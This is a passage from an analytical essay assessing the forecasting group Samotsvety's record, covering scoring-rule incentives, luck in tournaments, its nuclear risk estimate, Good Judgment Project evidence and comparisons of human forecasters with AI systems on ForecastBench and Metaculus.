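Sempere and Lawsen think this forecaster had stopped reporting his true probability. His comment does suggest that, but we can't tell from it what he believed or how far his entry was from his belief. The question closed on 26 September 2023, the day the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative credits him with a lead of 0.109. That is about a tenth of his total for the 2021 season, so he would still have had a strong season without it.

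Sempere was on the team that was winning under this rule, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, which makes the critique more credible. According to a footnote, one of the paper's authors was on a team with Yagudin but didn't share his "amoral maximizing perspective to such an extent". But the critique also means that at least one member of Samotsvety understood the flaw in detail by 2021, when many of the team's rivals probably didn't.

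Exaggeration could explain the team's lead only if the lead came from questions that could close early, and most of Lifland's didn't. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's list for January and February 2022, the 14 questions that asked for a number produced 69% of his lead. Nearly all of them were about totals or percentages over a fixed period, so the staff couldn't resolve them until the period ended. The list includes one question that closed very early with a "yes", on whether Russia would invade Ukraine, but Yagudin's small loss on it is hard to reconcile with a team policy of inflating such forecasts.

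### Luck and small question sets

Even a proper score doesn't guarantee honest forecasts if forecasters care about their rank. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) explains that forecasters do best by being truthful when they are paid according to their proper scores. On a leaderboard, however, someone who agrees with everybody else is unlikely to finish first, so it can be worth overstating the probability of a surprising outcome.

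Sempere and Lawsen simulated this in a five-question tournament with 30 other players, using Metaculus' scoring rule and questions with numerical answers. A player who knew the exact odds and reported them honestly finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting two of the five forecasts could raise this to 17.3%. The incentive to distort a single forecast became much weaker once a tournament had about ten questions, and both Foretell seasons had more than that.

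The 13.5% also shows how much luck affects the result. If the top three were picked at random from the 31 players, each player would have a 9.7% chance of being included, so perfect knowledge added less than four percentage points over five questions.

Lewis' results show how much luck can matter. On Good Judgment Open, his rank ranged from the top 0.1% to about the 60th percentile across different sets of questions. In his best set, he was on the right side of the crowd on all of about a dozen questions. On many of them, he had said something like 20% when the crowd said 40%, and none of those events happened. He thought he had been lucky, and if there were ten such events, each independent and with a true probability of 20%, the chance of none happening would be only 11%. In his bad set, he beat the crowd on most of the unlikely events but did badly on one question with an intermediate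 probability, which accounted for most of the result.

Lewis wrote that the top performers on a single question are invariably overconfident people who entered 0% or 100% on the first day and got lucky. The platform's topic rankings contain many such results. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence* leaderboard from late 2024, 12 of the top 20 had answered only one question. One of those 12 scored −0.764, better than Yagudin's total for the entire 2020 season. The first-place forecaster had answered 21 questions, but their profile on the site ranked them 109th for accuracy over an unstated period.

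Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, found in simulations that the winner of a large tournament is less likely than most people would expect to be one of the very best forecasters. Many contestants are usually only slightly worse, and one of them often wins by luck.

Lewis warned against judging people by their best finishes, because overconfidence produces more first places as well as more very bad results. That is a reason for caution about the contest wins on Samotsvety's profiles, such as Jared Leibowich's first place out of 7,000 in a 2021 Good Judgment contest. A forecaster's average score over every question they answered is better evidence, if there is something fair to compare it with.

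Of Samotsvety's first two wins, the one in 2020 is more vulnerable to this criticism. Lifland's 20 listed questions from that season add up to a 0.293 lead over the median, but 0.269 of it came from a single question, on how much new funding facial recognition companies would raise. Without that question, he was barely ahead. His early-2022 list depends much less on one question. His total lead there is 1.227, or 0.936 without his best question. He beat the median on 14 of the 20 questions in each list, so the difference is mostly in the size of his wins and losses.

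### What the competition rules out

Samotsvety's defenders have a good reply to much of this. Other active forecasters used the same site and scoring formula, so they could also answer more questions, update every week and exaggerate their forecasts. Yet Samotsvety beat every other team, including the paid Pro Forecasters, and finished first in more than one season.

The Pro Forecasters were very active, but their team score was close to zero, which is strong evidence that activity isn't the whole explanation. Repeated wins also make luck a poor explanation.

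The reply is weaker on exaggeration, because people can respond differently to the same incentive. A team that included one of the rule's leading critics was unusually well placed to exploit it. The Pro Forecasters may also have cared less about their rank because they received a stipend anyway, although they had been chosen for their track records.

The reply also doesn't establish how large Samotsvety's advantage was. The team could have finished first in several seasons even if the second-best team was nearly as accurate but less active. And the rankings don't show whether Samotsvety beat the crowd forecast on the many questions with several possible answers, where copying the crowd may have been enough to beat the median.

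Scoring the team's daily forecasts against the crowd forecasts in RAND's archive, with equal weight for each question, could settle most of this. The team's forecasts probably survive only if its members kept copies.

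## Checking the record from outside

Most of what the public knows about Samotsvety's record comes from Samotsvety. Its achievements page links to leaderboards that only people signed in to INFER could open, so the group added a screenshot of the 2021 season. RAND's archive now has the leaderboards, so it should be possible to confirm the group's first places in 2020 and 2021.

The claim about 2022 is less reliable. The page reads "We still hold 1st place in 2022", but Samotsvety had already published the same sentence in September 2022, when the season had more than three months left. Samotsvety may have written it about a mid-season lead and never updated it.

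Pineda's November 2020 article, published by the platform itself, put one Samotsvety founder, Nuño Sempere, in first place and another, Misha Yagudin, in the top 1%. The team hadn't won anything yet, so there was no reputation to protect. But these were individual rankings, published more than four months before the season ended.

For later years, Samotsvety's *Media mentions* quotes a Vox article which reported that the four members at the top of INFER's all-time ranking were further ahead of fifth place than fifth place was ahead of tenth. That ranking presumably favours more active forecasters, as the season rankings do. Vox also spoke to Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, who admired the group's accuracy and its habit of scoring itself. Matheny had funded forecasting research for the US intelligence agencies, so his opinion is well informed, but it doesn't add a new measurement.

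### The Astral Codex Ten contests

The best outside test so far is a contest Scott Alexander ran on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In January 2023 he asked readers for probabilities on 50 questions about the coming year, such as whether Joe Biden would be the leading candidate in the Democratic primary. About 3,300 people entered "Blind Mode", which allowed five minutes of research per question. Alexander then published their answers, and 460 people entered "Full Mode", where they could study those answers, look at prediction markets and take as long as they liked. Eric Neyman, who studies ways of combining forecasts, scored both sets of entries with a formula from Metaculus.

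Samotsvety came out in the 98th percentile, according to *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024). Alexander had run a smaller contest the year before, with 508 people and 71 questions, so some kinds of forecaster have results for both years:

| | Percentile, 2022 | Percentile, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 84th | 70th |
| Top scorers from 2022 who returned (average) | | 88th |
| Prediction markets (mostly Manifold in 2022, only Manifold in 2023) | 99.5th | 89th |
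| Average of all participants' forecasts | 84th | 95th |
| Average of superforecasters' forecasts | 97th | between 95th and 98th |
| Samotsvety | | 98th |
| Metaculus | | 99.5th |

About 65 of the 3,300 people in Blind Mode would have beaten Samotsvety, which is an excellent result. The group also beat the pooled forecasts of the superforecasters who took part.

Alexander reports two caveats. One member did the work and "ran it by" the others, who didn't object. The group also couldn't formally enter, for legal reasons that Alexander found satisfactory, and sent its answers in later, so he had to trust that they dated from January.

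Alexander thanks Jonathan Mann together with Samotsvety, so Mann was presumably the member who did the work. If so, this was close to a test of one superforecaster and didn't test the weekly discussions or the pooling of separate estimates that produced the AI number. Pooling seems to help a lot. In 2023 the median superforecaster was in the 70th percentile, while the average of their forecasts was above the 95th. An entry that pooled eleven members' forecasts might have done even better, or it might have done worse if the member who did the work was the group's best forecaster.

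The late entry matters because a few weeks of news can make questions about the year much easier. There is no sign that anybody cheated, but an outside test is meant to let readers judge accuracy without relying on the team's word. It's also unclear whether the member kept to five minutes per question. If not, the comparison was a bit unfair to the superforecasters in Blind Mode.

Luck probably explains part of the 98th-percentile result. Five of the 15 top scorers in 2022 entered again, and on average they fell to the 88th percentile. Alexander concludes that most winners have about 90th-percentile skill and that luck accounts for the rest of their score. The 2022 winner, a forecasting researcher at Amazon, said he had chosen answers to maximize his chance of finishing first. He thought he would have done much worse than average if Russia hadn't invaded Ukraine.

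Samotsvety's result should be discounted less than that. Alexander identified the 2022 winners after seeing everybody's scores, so he was bound to pick people who had been lucky. But he reported Samotsvety's score because the team was already famous, and he would presumably have reported a bad score too. Still, chance can strongly affect a score based on 50 questions about a single year, especially when several of them depend on the same war. The prediction markets' drop from the 99.5th percentile to the 89th gives some idea of how much results can vary.

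Alexander concluded that Metaculus beats superforecasters, prediction markets and "(probably, most of the time) Samotsvety". One contest is weak evidence for that ranking, but anyone inclined to defer to Samotsvety because of its score should be at least as willing to defer to Metaculus.

### Scores on Good Judgment Open

Samotsvety profiles sixteen members, and twelve of them list a Brier score from Good Judgment Open. Mann has the lowest error, at 63% of the median, and belikewater has the highest, at 82%. The average is 73%.

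The three founders average 71% and the nine who joined later average 73%, so the later members look about as accurate as the team that won on Foretell. That would count in favor of the AI estimate, since most of the people behind it were later members.

But the recruits' figures probably overstate their skill. Most of them were invited for their strong records, often on this same site, so their later forecasts should regress toward the mean and be somewhat worse than their profiles suggest.

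We can roughly estimate the size of this effect from Alexander's returning winners. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 15 of 508 people are on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the 88th percentile is about 1.2 above it. So the winners kept roughly half of their lead. If Samotsvety's recruits also kept half of theirs, their error would be about 87% of the median instead of 73%. That is probably too pessimistic, because luck matters less in a long record than in a single contest. Five returning winners are also a tiny sample, but the true figure is likely between 73% and 87%.

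The founders have less of this problem. They became known for winning on Foretell, so their scores on Good Judgment Open are a fairly independent check on their accuracy, and they did well there.

These scores also depend on how active a forecaster stays. According to Sam Glover's profile, his score "increased significantly" (got worse) after he stopped being active in late 2021. The median is a modest standard because anyone can sign up for the website, so beating it by 27% doesn't show that someone would beat a panel of experienced forecasters.

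### One large bet

In September 2022 Samotsvety was also fourth on the leaderboard of Insight Prediction, a new site where people bet real money. On its page, the group attributes the ranking to "one (1) large bet" that Russia would invade Ukraine.

In *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022), Alexander quotes the site's founder, Douglas Campbell, apologizing for the market's inaccuracy. Traders exchanged nearly $400,000, but on the eve of the invasion the price implied only a 78% chance of it. A single trader had bought the vast majority of the "No" shares, which was enough to hold the price down because only a handful of people were on the site. Campbell estimated that someone who had made $20,000 on the invasion could have made $200,000.

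Samotsvety deserves some credit for noticing that the price was wrong and acting on it, but one bet is weak evidence of skill. If the group had bought at a fair price of 50%, somebody with no insight who bet on the invasion would have won half the time, so even a bettor who could see the future would have been only twice as likely to win. The rank also depends on how much money the group was willing to risk, which has little to do with accuracy.

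### Lifland's case against the superforecasters

Eli Lifland thinks Samotsvety forecasts better than superforecasters, probably most of all on AI but also in general. When other forecasters pressed him on this in an online discussion, he gave three pieces of evidence.

He considered the INFER leaderboard the strongest evidence. He, Sempere and Yagudin had each done much better there than at least a few superforecasters, and no superforecaster had finished above them. This counts in the group's favour, but "at least a few" may mean very few people, and some of them may not have taken the site seriously.

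He also pointed to the invasion of Ukraine. A few weeks beforehand, superforecasters put the chance of no invasion at 84%, while Lifland put it at 55%. On the 0-to-1 scale, those forecasts would have Brier scores of 0.71 and 0.30. Both thought peace was more likely, and Lifland says Metaculus was close to his number, so the example mostly shows that the superforecasters did badly.

The last example was the Delta variant of COVID-19. Superforecasters gave a 14% chance that the seven-day median of daily cases would rise above 140,000, and a 2% chance that it would pass 210,000. It peaked at about 150,000. Lifland called this weak evidence, although he still found the 2% crazily low. The median stayed well below 210,000, so readers have only his judgment that 2% was too low. It did pass 140,000, but events that a well-calibrated group puts at 14% should happen about one time in seven.

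Another forecaster in the discussion objected that the examples were selected. He had followed COVID closely and found the Delta question so easy that he doubted it was typical of superforecasters' work, though he later allowed that it had seemed easy partly because he knew a lot about the outbreak in Britain. Anyone who looks for cases where a good group got something obviously wrong will find a few. Lifland replied that he hadn't searched through their forecasts. He had looked at the superforecasters' public dashboard on perhaps 25 to 50 days over several years, and it showed only about five forecasts at a time. He had also written down his disagreement in advance in both cases. His reply weakens the objection, but the two cases still stood out from a fair number of forecasts he had seen.

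A superforecaster who joined the discussion partly agreed with Lifland. He said superforecasters don't always try very hard because nobody rewards them for researching every question in depth. He thought Samotsvety was close to an ideal group, though it had less diverse members than Good Judgment and Metaculus and lacked their more sophisticated pooling algorithms. If he is right, some of Samotsvety's advantage comes from working harder on each question and would shrink whenever members were short of time.

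Lifland agreed that a set of questions chosen in advance would be a better test, and said he would be excited to see a tournament between Samotsvety, the superforecasters and any other interested teams. He added that outsiders can't make this comparison because most superforecasters' predictions are private.

Nobody seems to have held that tournament. Alexander's 2023 contest comes closest, since he fixed the questions beforehand and both groups answered them. The results give Lifland's view some support. Samotsvety scored higher than the pooled superforecasters, but by no more than about three percentile points, and the caveats about who did the work and when still apply.

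### The nuclear forecast

Some of the group's most widely read forecasts are about nuclear war. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Ukraine Post #8* that scoring rules and bets are essentially useless on that subject, and that people can only look back at whether their reasoning was good. The same is true of forecasts about AI takeover. An expert has examined the group's reasoning about nuclear war in detail.

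In March 2022, about two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Samotsvety (2022) asked eight forecasters, five of them members of the group at the time, how likely a Londoner was to die in a nuclear explosion within a month. Their combined estimate was 24 in a million. For someone with 50 years left to live, that is an expected loss of about ten hours of life, and the group advised against leaving the city.

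The review came from J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear policy specialist who had worked on an arms control treaty for the US Senate. Scoblic (2022), in *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast*, went through the estimate step by step and supplied his own numbers, with heavy caveats:

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia kills someone in the next month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
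| If so, a nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% |
| If so, well-informed people fail to get out first | 25% | 70% |
| Share of those still there who die | 78% | 78% |
| Risk of death (all four multiplied) | 24 micromorts | 370 micromorts |

Scoblic's overall risk is 15 times higher, even though the two sides nearly agree on the chance of a nuclear exchange. He based his figure for an exchange on a 5% chance of a conventional war between NATO and Russia within a year and a 25% chance that such a war would turn nuclear.

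Scoblic's sharpest criticisms were about facts. The group had argued that the risk was lower than in the Cold War because of "new de-escalation methods", but linked to a page about the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963. Several of the treaties that had made the two arsenals more predictable had since collapsed. The group also thought Russia would be reluctant to target huge numbers of civilians, but Scoblic pointed out that Russian doctrine calls for strikes on administrative and political centres, which makes London an obvious target. The larger issue was whether a nuclear war can stay limited once it has started. Strategists have argued about this since the beginning of the Cold War, and he thought 18% was a surprisingly confident answer.

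Yagudin and Sempere replied that two corrections would close most of the gap. They said Scoblic's 70% was too high because their readers would leave London before any nuclear exchange. They also said he had relied on an earlier estimate of 0.38% a year for a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia, which was a simple average of several people's probabilities. The geometric mean of odds, which they preferred, gives 0.13% a year.

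The correction about leaving early is fair. In *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), Alexander calls this part of the gap a "fake disagreement", because the two sides imagined people leaving at different times. Scoblic accepted that people who left that early would have a better chance, but wondered how many readers would actually leave then and stay away for months.

The other correction doesn't work as well. Scoblic had mentioned the 0.38%, but he calculated his final number from the chance of a conventional war and the chance that it would escalate. Even with Samotsvety's figures for the exchange and for escaping, his estimate would have been 3.6 times theirs, because he thought a strike on London was 3.6 times as likely. This was the biggest disagreement, and the claim to have bridged the gap did not account for it.

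Yagudin and Sempere did defend the 18% separately. They argued that the answer to a complex question doesn't have to be near 50%. With no way to choose between four possible outcomes (an isolated accident, a war contained in Ukraine, a war contained in Europe, or escalation to places like London), each should get 25%. They put the chance of escalation lower because both sides would want to avoid the destruction of London and Moscow. Scoblic answered that the result depends on how one draws up the list. Someone could split "contained in Ukraine" into one battlefield, one region and the whole country, and the chance of escalation would fall even though nobody had learned anything. He was right, and neither he nor they had a principled way to choose the list.

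The group seems too generous to itself in later describing the review as a good sign overall, given that experts tend to be more pessimistic than forecasters. The two sides did end up closer than 15 to 1, and some members updated their views in response to the remaining disagreements. But the expert had found factual mistakes in the group's published reasoning and still disagreed with the group about the most important step.

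The pooling method mattered about as much as the disagreement with Scoblic. Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest forecasts before combining the rest because some were extreme, with individual totals ranging from 0.0001 to 112.5 micromorts. Dropping them was sensible, but it raised the combined estimate about eightfold, from 3.1 to 24 micromorts.

There was also a question about what the headline number meant. In the comments, Lifland at first put a 25% chance on the estimate being at least ten times too low, including a 5% chance that it was 100 times too low. Another commenter worked out what that implied. If *X* is the published risk, the expected risk is

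0.75*X* + 0.20 × 10*X* + 0.05 × 100*X* = 7.75*X*

Lifland agreed that the group should perhaps have reported this kind of average instead of its best guess. After reconsidering, he lowered his estimates of the chance of a large error to about 10% and 0.5%, but he thought they would still roughly double the published figure.

In October 2022, with the war going badly for Russia, Samotsvety (2022) published an update by seven forecasters. They gave a 5.3% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month, and a 16% chance within a year. Individual forecasts for the month ranged from 0.1% to 27%.

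Readers soon found problems. One noticed that a combined figure didn't match the individual forecasts; Sempere had left one of them out. Another checked whether each person's answers were consistent, and only three of the seven passed every check. Four people, for example, directly estimated the chance of a strike on London in October at no less than eight times what their own step-by-step answers implied. This reader thought the pooling was mainly filtering out answers that people hadn't thought through. Sempere said some of this came from working fast, and Yagudin agreed that they should have checked for it beforehand.

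The update also misreported Scoblic. It had him giving a 5% chance to a nuclear exchange within a month, when his 5% was for a conventional war within a year. That made his risk for London look almost 50 times higher than it was. (The press made similar mistakes about the group. CNN reported its 0.8% annual chance of any deadly NATO-Russia nuclear exchange as the chance of a nuclear attack on London, and Samotsvety corrected this on its own site.)

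To its credit, the group published every individual forecast, which let readers find the inconsistencies, and it fixed the missing forecast quickly. Sempere also wrote that a former senior US official had told him there was a 20% chance of Russian nuclear use by the end of the year. He had thought this was too high, and now regretted not deferring to the official more.

Russia didn't use a nuclear weapon in the year that followed. On the 0-to-1 scale, the group's 16% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.026, and the member who had said 42% gets 0.18. The member who had said 0.5% gets the best score, and would have gotten it whether they had judged the danger well or barely thought about it.

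## Comparing other skilled forecasting groups

A few hundred resolved questions are much better evidence than one, and the Good Judgment Project has a record of that size.

### The Good Judgment Project

In the tournament the project won, five teams and an official control group answered questions from IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. A typical question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013 (Kokotajlo 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). Most questions resolved within one to twelve months. The organizers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%, so almost every question could separate good forecasters from bad ones, unlike Foretell's many questions on Chinese attacks.

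Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who led the project, recruited thousands of volunteers online. They combined the volunteers' forecasts and then pushed the result closer to 0% or 100%, since averages tend to be too close to 50%. According to Tetlock, the project beat the control group by 60% in its first year and by 78% in its second. It beat its university rivals by 30% to 70%.

Kokotajlo infers that these percentages are reductions in Brier score. If so, the 78% doesn't fit well with his other numbers. He puts the project's pooled forecasts at about 0.13 on the 0-to-2 scale, so a 78% reduction would mean the control group scored about 0.60. That is worse than the 0.53 someone would have scored by giving equal odds to every possible answer. He also reports that the best individual in the second year scored 0.14 and was "more than 60%" better than the control group, which suggests that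 the control group scored 0.35 to 0.40 and the project beat it by around 65%. Tetlock may have used a different set of questions or a different calculation. The project clearly did much better than the control group, but the exact margin is uncertain.

Thousands of volunteers and a carefully tuned formula produced those margins. Samotsvety is more like the project's small teams of superforecasters, which discussed questions on private forums. Tetlock says ordinary teams beat the crowd by about 10%, prediction markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, and superforecaster teams beat the markets by 15% to 30%. If these gains compound, a superforecaster team's error was 39% to 50% lower than the crowd's. Samotsvety has no comparable percentage because the Foretell leaderboards give its lead in points but not its Brier score.

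### What the persistence says about skill

Roughly 70% of the project's superforecasters kept their status the next year. If the yearly rankings had been pure luck, about 2% of them would have made the top 2% again.

So luck can't be the main explanation, but the 70% probably overstates how stable individual skill is. Across all the forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65. If scores follow a bell curve, this implies that only about 27% of the top 2% would stay there the next year. The likely reason for the difference is that the project put its new superforecasters in elite teams, so they had better help in their second year than most competitors. In a 2017 paper, Mellers and other researchers from the project wrote that superforecasters became more accurate in this "richer setting".

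Samotsvety's record held up fairly well over time, since its three founders ranked even higher in their second Foretell season than in their first. But this evidence covers only three people over two seasons, while the Good Judgment Project repeated its test every year on a much larger group.

For estimating how far the scores of Samotsvety's later members should regress, the 0.65 is also more useful than the results of five returning contest winners. On Good Judgment Open, these members' average error is 27% below the median. If they keep 65% of that lead, their error on new questions would be about 18% below the median. They would still be good forecasters, but noticeably less impressive than their profiles suggest.

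The project also measured how accuracy changed with how far ahead people forecast. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Comparable data from Samotsvety would be useful because 2100 is so far away, but the group has published none.

### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts?

Many people trust generalist forecasters over specialists because of the claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 25% to 30%, even though the analysts could read classified information. The columnist David Ignatius reported a 30% margin in the Washington Post in November 2013, apparently from leaked results. Tetlock was more careful than most people who repeat the claim, saying that the Good Judgment Project had outperformed a prediction market inside the intelligence community, whose traders were professional analysts, by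 "25 or 30 percent".

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin for their consultancy, Arb, examines the claim. Yagudin is one of Samotsvety's founders, so he had no obvious motive to weaken the case for forecasters. The best source they found was an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, which compares the project's forecasts with the analysts' on 139 questions. The analysts' market had a Brier score of 0.23, and the project's best method had 0.15, or 35% lower. However, the project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and a simple average of its forecasters' predictions did notably worse.

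So the project's forecasters were better than the analysts, level with them or worse, depending on how the researchers combined the forecasts. The best-performing method took recent forecasts from selected people, gave more weight to those with good track records, relevant expertise and promising test results, and pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. The researchers picked it afterwards from about twenty methods, though several others came within 2% of it. Nobody applied the same method to the analysts' forecasts, but Leech and Yagudin think doing so would probably have closed part of the gap.

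The scoring may have helped the project too. The project scored its volunteers by a daily average of Brier scores, which rewards exaggerated probabilities on questions that can close early, the same flaw Sempere and Lawsen found on Foretell. The traders in both markets worked under a rule without this flaw.

A commenter, Tim Oliver, then pointed out that the winning method drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers and only a few dozen superforecasters. Yagudin initially defended the usual description, which the project's researchers had used in their 2017 paper, but Good Judgment confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only pool. Yagudin added a correction saying he knew of no research that compared superforecasters with the analysts' market. Oliver also noted that the questions in Goldstein's paper ran until May 2014, so the paper can't be where Ignatius got his number in 2013.

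The original claim still has indirect support. Superforecaster teams beat the project's own market by 15% to 30%, and that market was about level with the analysts' market, so superforecasters would probably have beaten the analysts' market too. But the analysts' market may be a poor measure of what analysts know. Christian Ruhl, who has co-written a white paper on government forecasting, noted in the comments that analysts chose which questions to answer. A specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing at the price of the ruble, and some analysts may have treated the market as a game.

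Intelligence analysts mostly write reports. When researchers tried to compare the US intelligence community's prediction market with those reports, they had to ask readers what probabilities the reports implied. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, objected that the accuracy of the readers' interpretations had a correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of their personal forecasts. The comparison may therefore have measured the readers' own forecasting accuracy more than the accuracy of the reports.

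Leech and Yagudin found few other studies that compare skilled forecasters with experts. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. Only one study, an unpublished extension of another, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%. Tetlock's 2005 book on expert judgment does not provide this comparison, because the "dilettantes" who matched the experts in it were themselves experts, with PhDs in other areas. More recently, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

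The 30% figure is not a good enough reason to prefer Samotsvety's judgment to that of specialists, though this evidence doesn't suggest that skilled forecasters are worse than experts. Leech and Yagudin give a 33% probability that expertise, basic training and regular practice are enough to match the best forecasters.

### Superforecasters on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. It generates "dataset questions" automatically from data series such as stock prices and economic statistics, and takes "market questions" from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The superforecasters answered in 2024, and AI systems have kept entering since then.

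Early in 2026 the superforecasters were still ahead. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, gave them a Brier score of 0.086, against 0.103 for the two best AI systems. (These are on the 0-to-1 scale, with an adjustment for difficulty.) They also converted the scores into a new measure:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

The superforecasters scored 70.6% and the best AI systems 67.9%, on a scale where a perfect forecaster gets 100% and one who always says 50% gets 50%. A score of 70.6% is what someone would get by giving a 70.6% chance to everything that happened and 29.4% to everything that didn't. It is not the share of questions the superforecasters got right. The 2.7-point gap was slightly more than the best AI systems had gained over the previous year.

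Most of that gap soon closed. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which often need judgment about one-off events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that in April the superforecasters had led the nearest AI entrant on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8.

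Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that this is parity. It argues in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with a snapshot from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their answers. The company has an interest in the outcome, but its objection is reasonable, because teams in the original tournament were 23% more accurate than individuals on average. ForecastBench does use the superforecasters' median, which gives them the benefit of pooling but not of discussion. The Institute concedes that its statistical method for linking 2024 results to present ones becomes less reliable over time.

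Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems mostly copy market prices. *The copier line*, an analysis of 423,396 resolved market forecasts, measures how well copying would do. Of 527 entries on ForecastBench, 442 scored significantly worse than repeating the market price would have. The superforecasters' median beat the price by 0.017 Brier points and Cassi's system beat it by 0.022, but neither difference is statistically significant after correcting for the number of entries tested.

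Samotsvety's Foretell scores don't allow this comparison on every question, but the superforecasters' result suggests that any advantage over a good crowd forecast is likely to be small. That result is based on 57 market questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.002 to 0.035, so even this well-known group has barely shown that it can beat a good market. The superforecasters' 521 dataset questions can't add to this evidence because they have no market prices.

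Scott Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn, which would replace the 2024 baseline.

### The Metaculus Pros

Metaculus compares its Pros with AI systems on new questions each season, so its human scores stay current. The method in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* avoids several problems with Foretell's leaderboard. Staff drew a random sample from the questions that AI bots were going to answer, and ten Pros had three days to forecast each one. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots and scored both groups on the forecasts they held when the question closed. Every question had the same weight, so nobody could rank higher by answering earlier or more often.

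For most questions, Metaculus took the median forecast of the ten Pros and the median of ten leading bots, which it had picked for their results on other questions. When a yes-or-no question resolves "yes", the bots' score against the Pros is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

A negative score means that the Pros were more accurate.

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
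|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The last two rows are based on 93 and 99 questions. A score of −20 means the Pros typically put about 22% more probability on the right answer, such as 61% where the bots said 50%. At −1.25, the difference is about 1%. In the latest results, which Wilson (2026) published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the bots scored −0.26, which is practically a tie.

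Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, analyzed the earlier period separately, testing twelve AI models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. Metaculus had paid successful forecasters to answer 198 of them. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135 on the main set, but frontier models still did significantly worse than those forecasters.

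The bots improved a great deal, so the Pros' shrinking lead doesn't mean that the Pros became worse. In spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros still each outscored every bot, and by summer four did. These results are good evidence that the Pros are skilled, but they don't show whether the Pros are better than superforecasters or Samotsvety, because neither group answered the same questions. Metaculus also sells the services of the Pros it scores, although it has kept publishing the results as their advantage disappeared.

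### The Swift Centre and Sentinel

The Swift Centre and Sentinel share members with Samotsvety, but its record doesn't establish their accuracy, which also depends on who answers each group's questions, how much time they spend and how they combine their estimates. Scores on the forecasts each group published under its own name would be better evidence.

Such scores will be less informative for large-scale catastrophes, Sentinel's main subject, because these rarely happen. Suppose a team gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent disasters and none occurs. Its Brier score would be nearly perfect, but if the true chance of each disaster had been 2%, there would still have been a 13% chance of seeing none. That score would therefore be only weak evidence that the team hadn't underestimated the danger by half. Forecasts of smaller events that lead up to a catastrophe would be a better test.

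### The records side by side

Anyone can download the Good Judgment Project's forecasts and recalculate its scores, which isn't possible for most of Samotsvety's record.

| Group | Questions | Compared with | Who did the scoring | Are the data public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, 2011–2015 | Hundreds | Official control group and rival teams | IARPA ran the tournament; Tetlock reported the margins | Yes |
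| Good Judgment Project's best method | 139 | Intelligence analysts' prediction market | Goldstein and colleagues | The project's forecasts are; much of the analysts' side is classified |
| Superforecasters on ForecastBench, 2024 | 57 market and 521 dataset | AI systems | Forecasting Research Institute | Yes |
| Metaculus Pros, spring 2026 | 99 | Ten leading AI bots | Metaculus | Researchers can request them |
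| Samotsvety on Foretell, 2021 | At least 27; exact number unpublished | Other teams and the typical participant | The platform | Leaderboards and outcomes are; individual forecasts probably aren't |
| Samotsvety in the Astral Codex Ten contest, 2023 | 50 | About 3,300 readers | Eric Neyman | Readers' answers are |

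## Checking which questions were scored and whether accuracy carries over to AI

Foretell's results are less relevant to an AI takeover than its many questions about AI can make them sound. Nearly all of those questions were about statistics, such as how many AI papers researchers would post online in the next few months. Forecasters could answer them well without knowing what AI systems would be able to do or whether those systems would be dangerous.

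### What the platform asked

CSET analyzed the first 16 metric questions to resolve on Foretell. They included questions on US-China trade, the share of O-1 visas (for people of extraordinary ability) going to Chinese nationals, the number of AI papers, the Defense Department's spending on AI contracts, and US job postings that required machine-learning skills. Forecasters usually divided 100% probability among several ranges. A later version of the jobs question had five ranges, from under 70,000 postings in six months to over 130,000.

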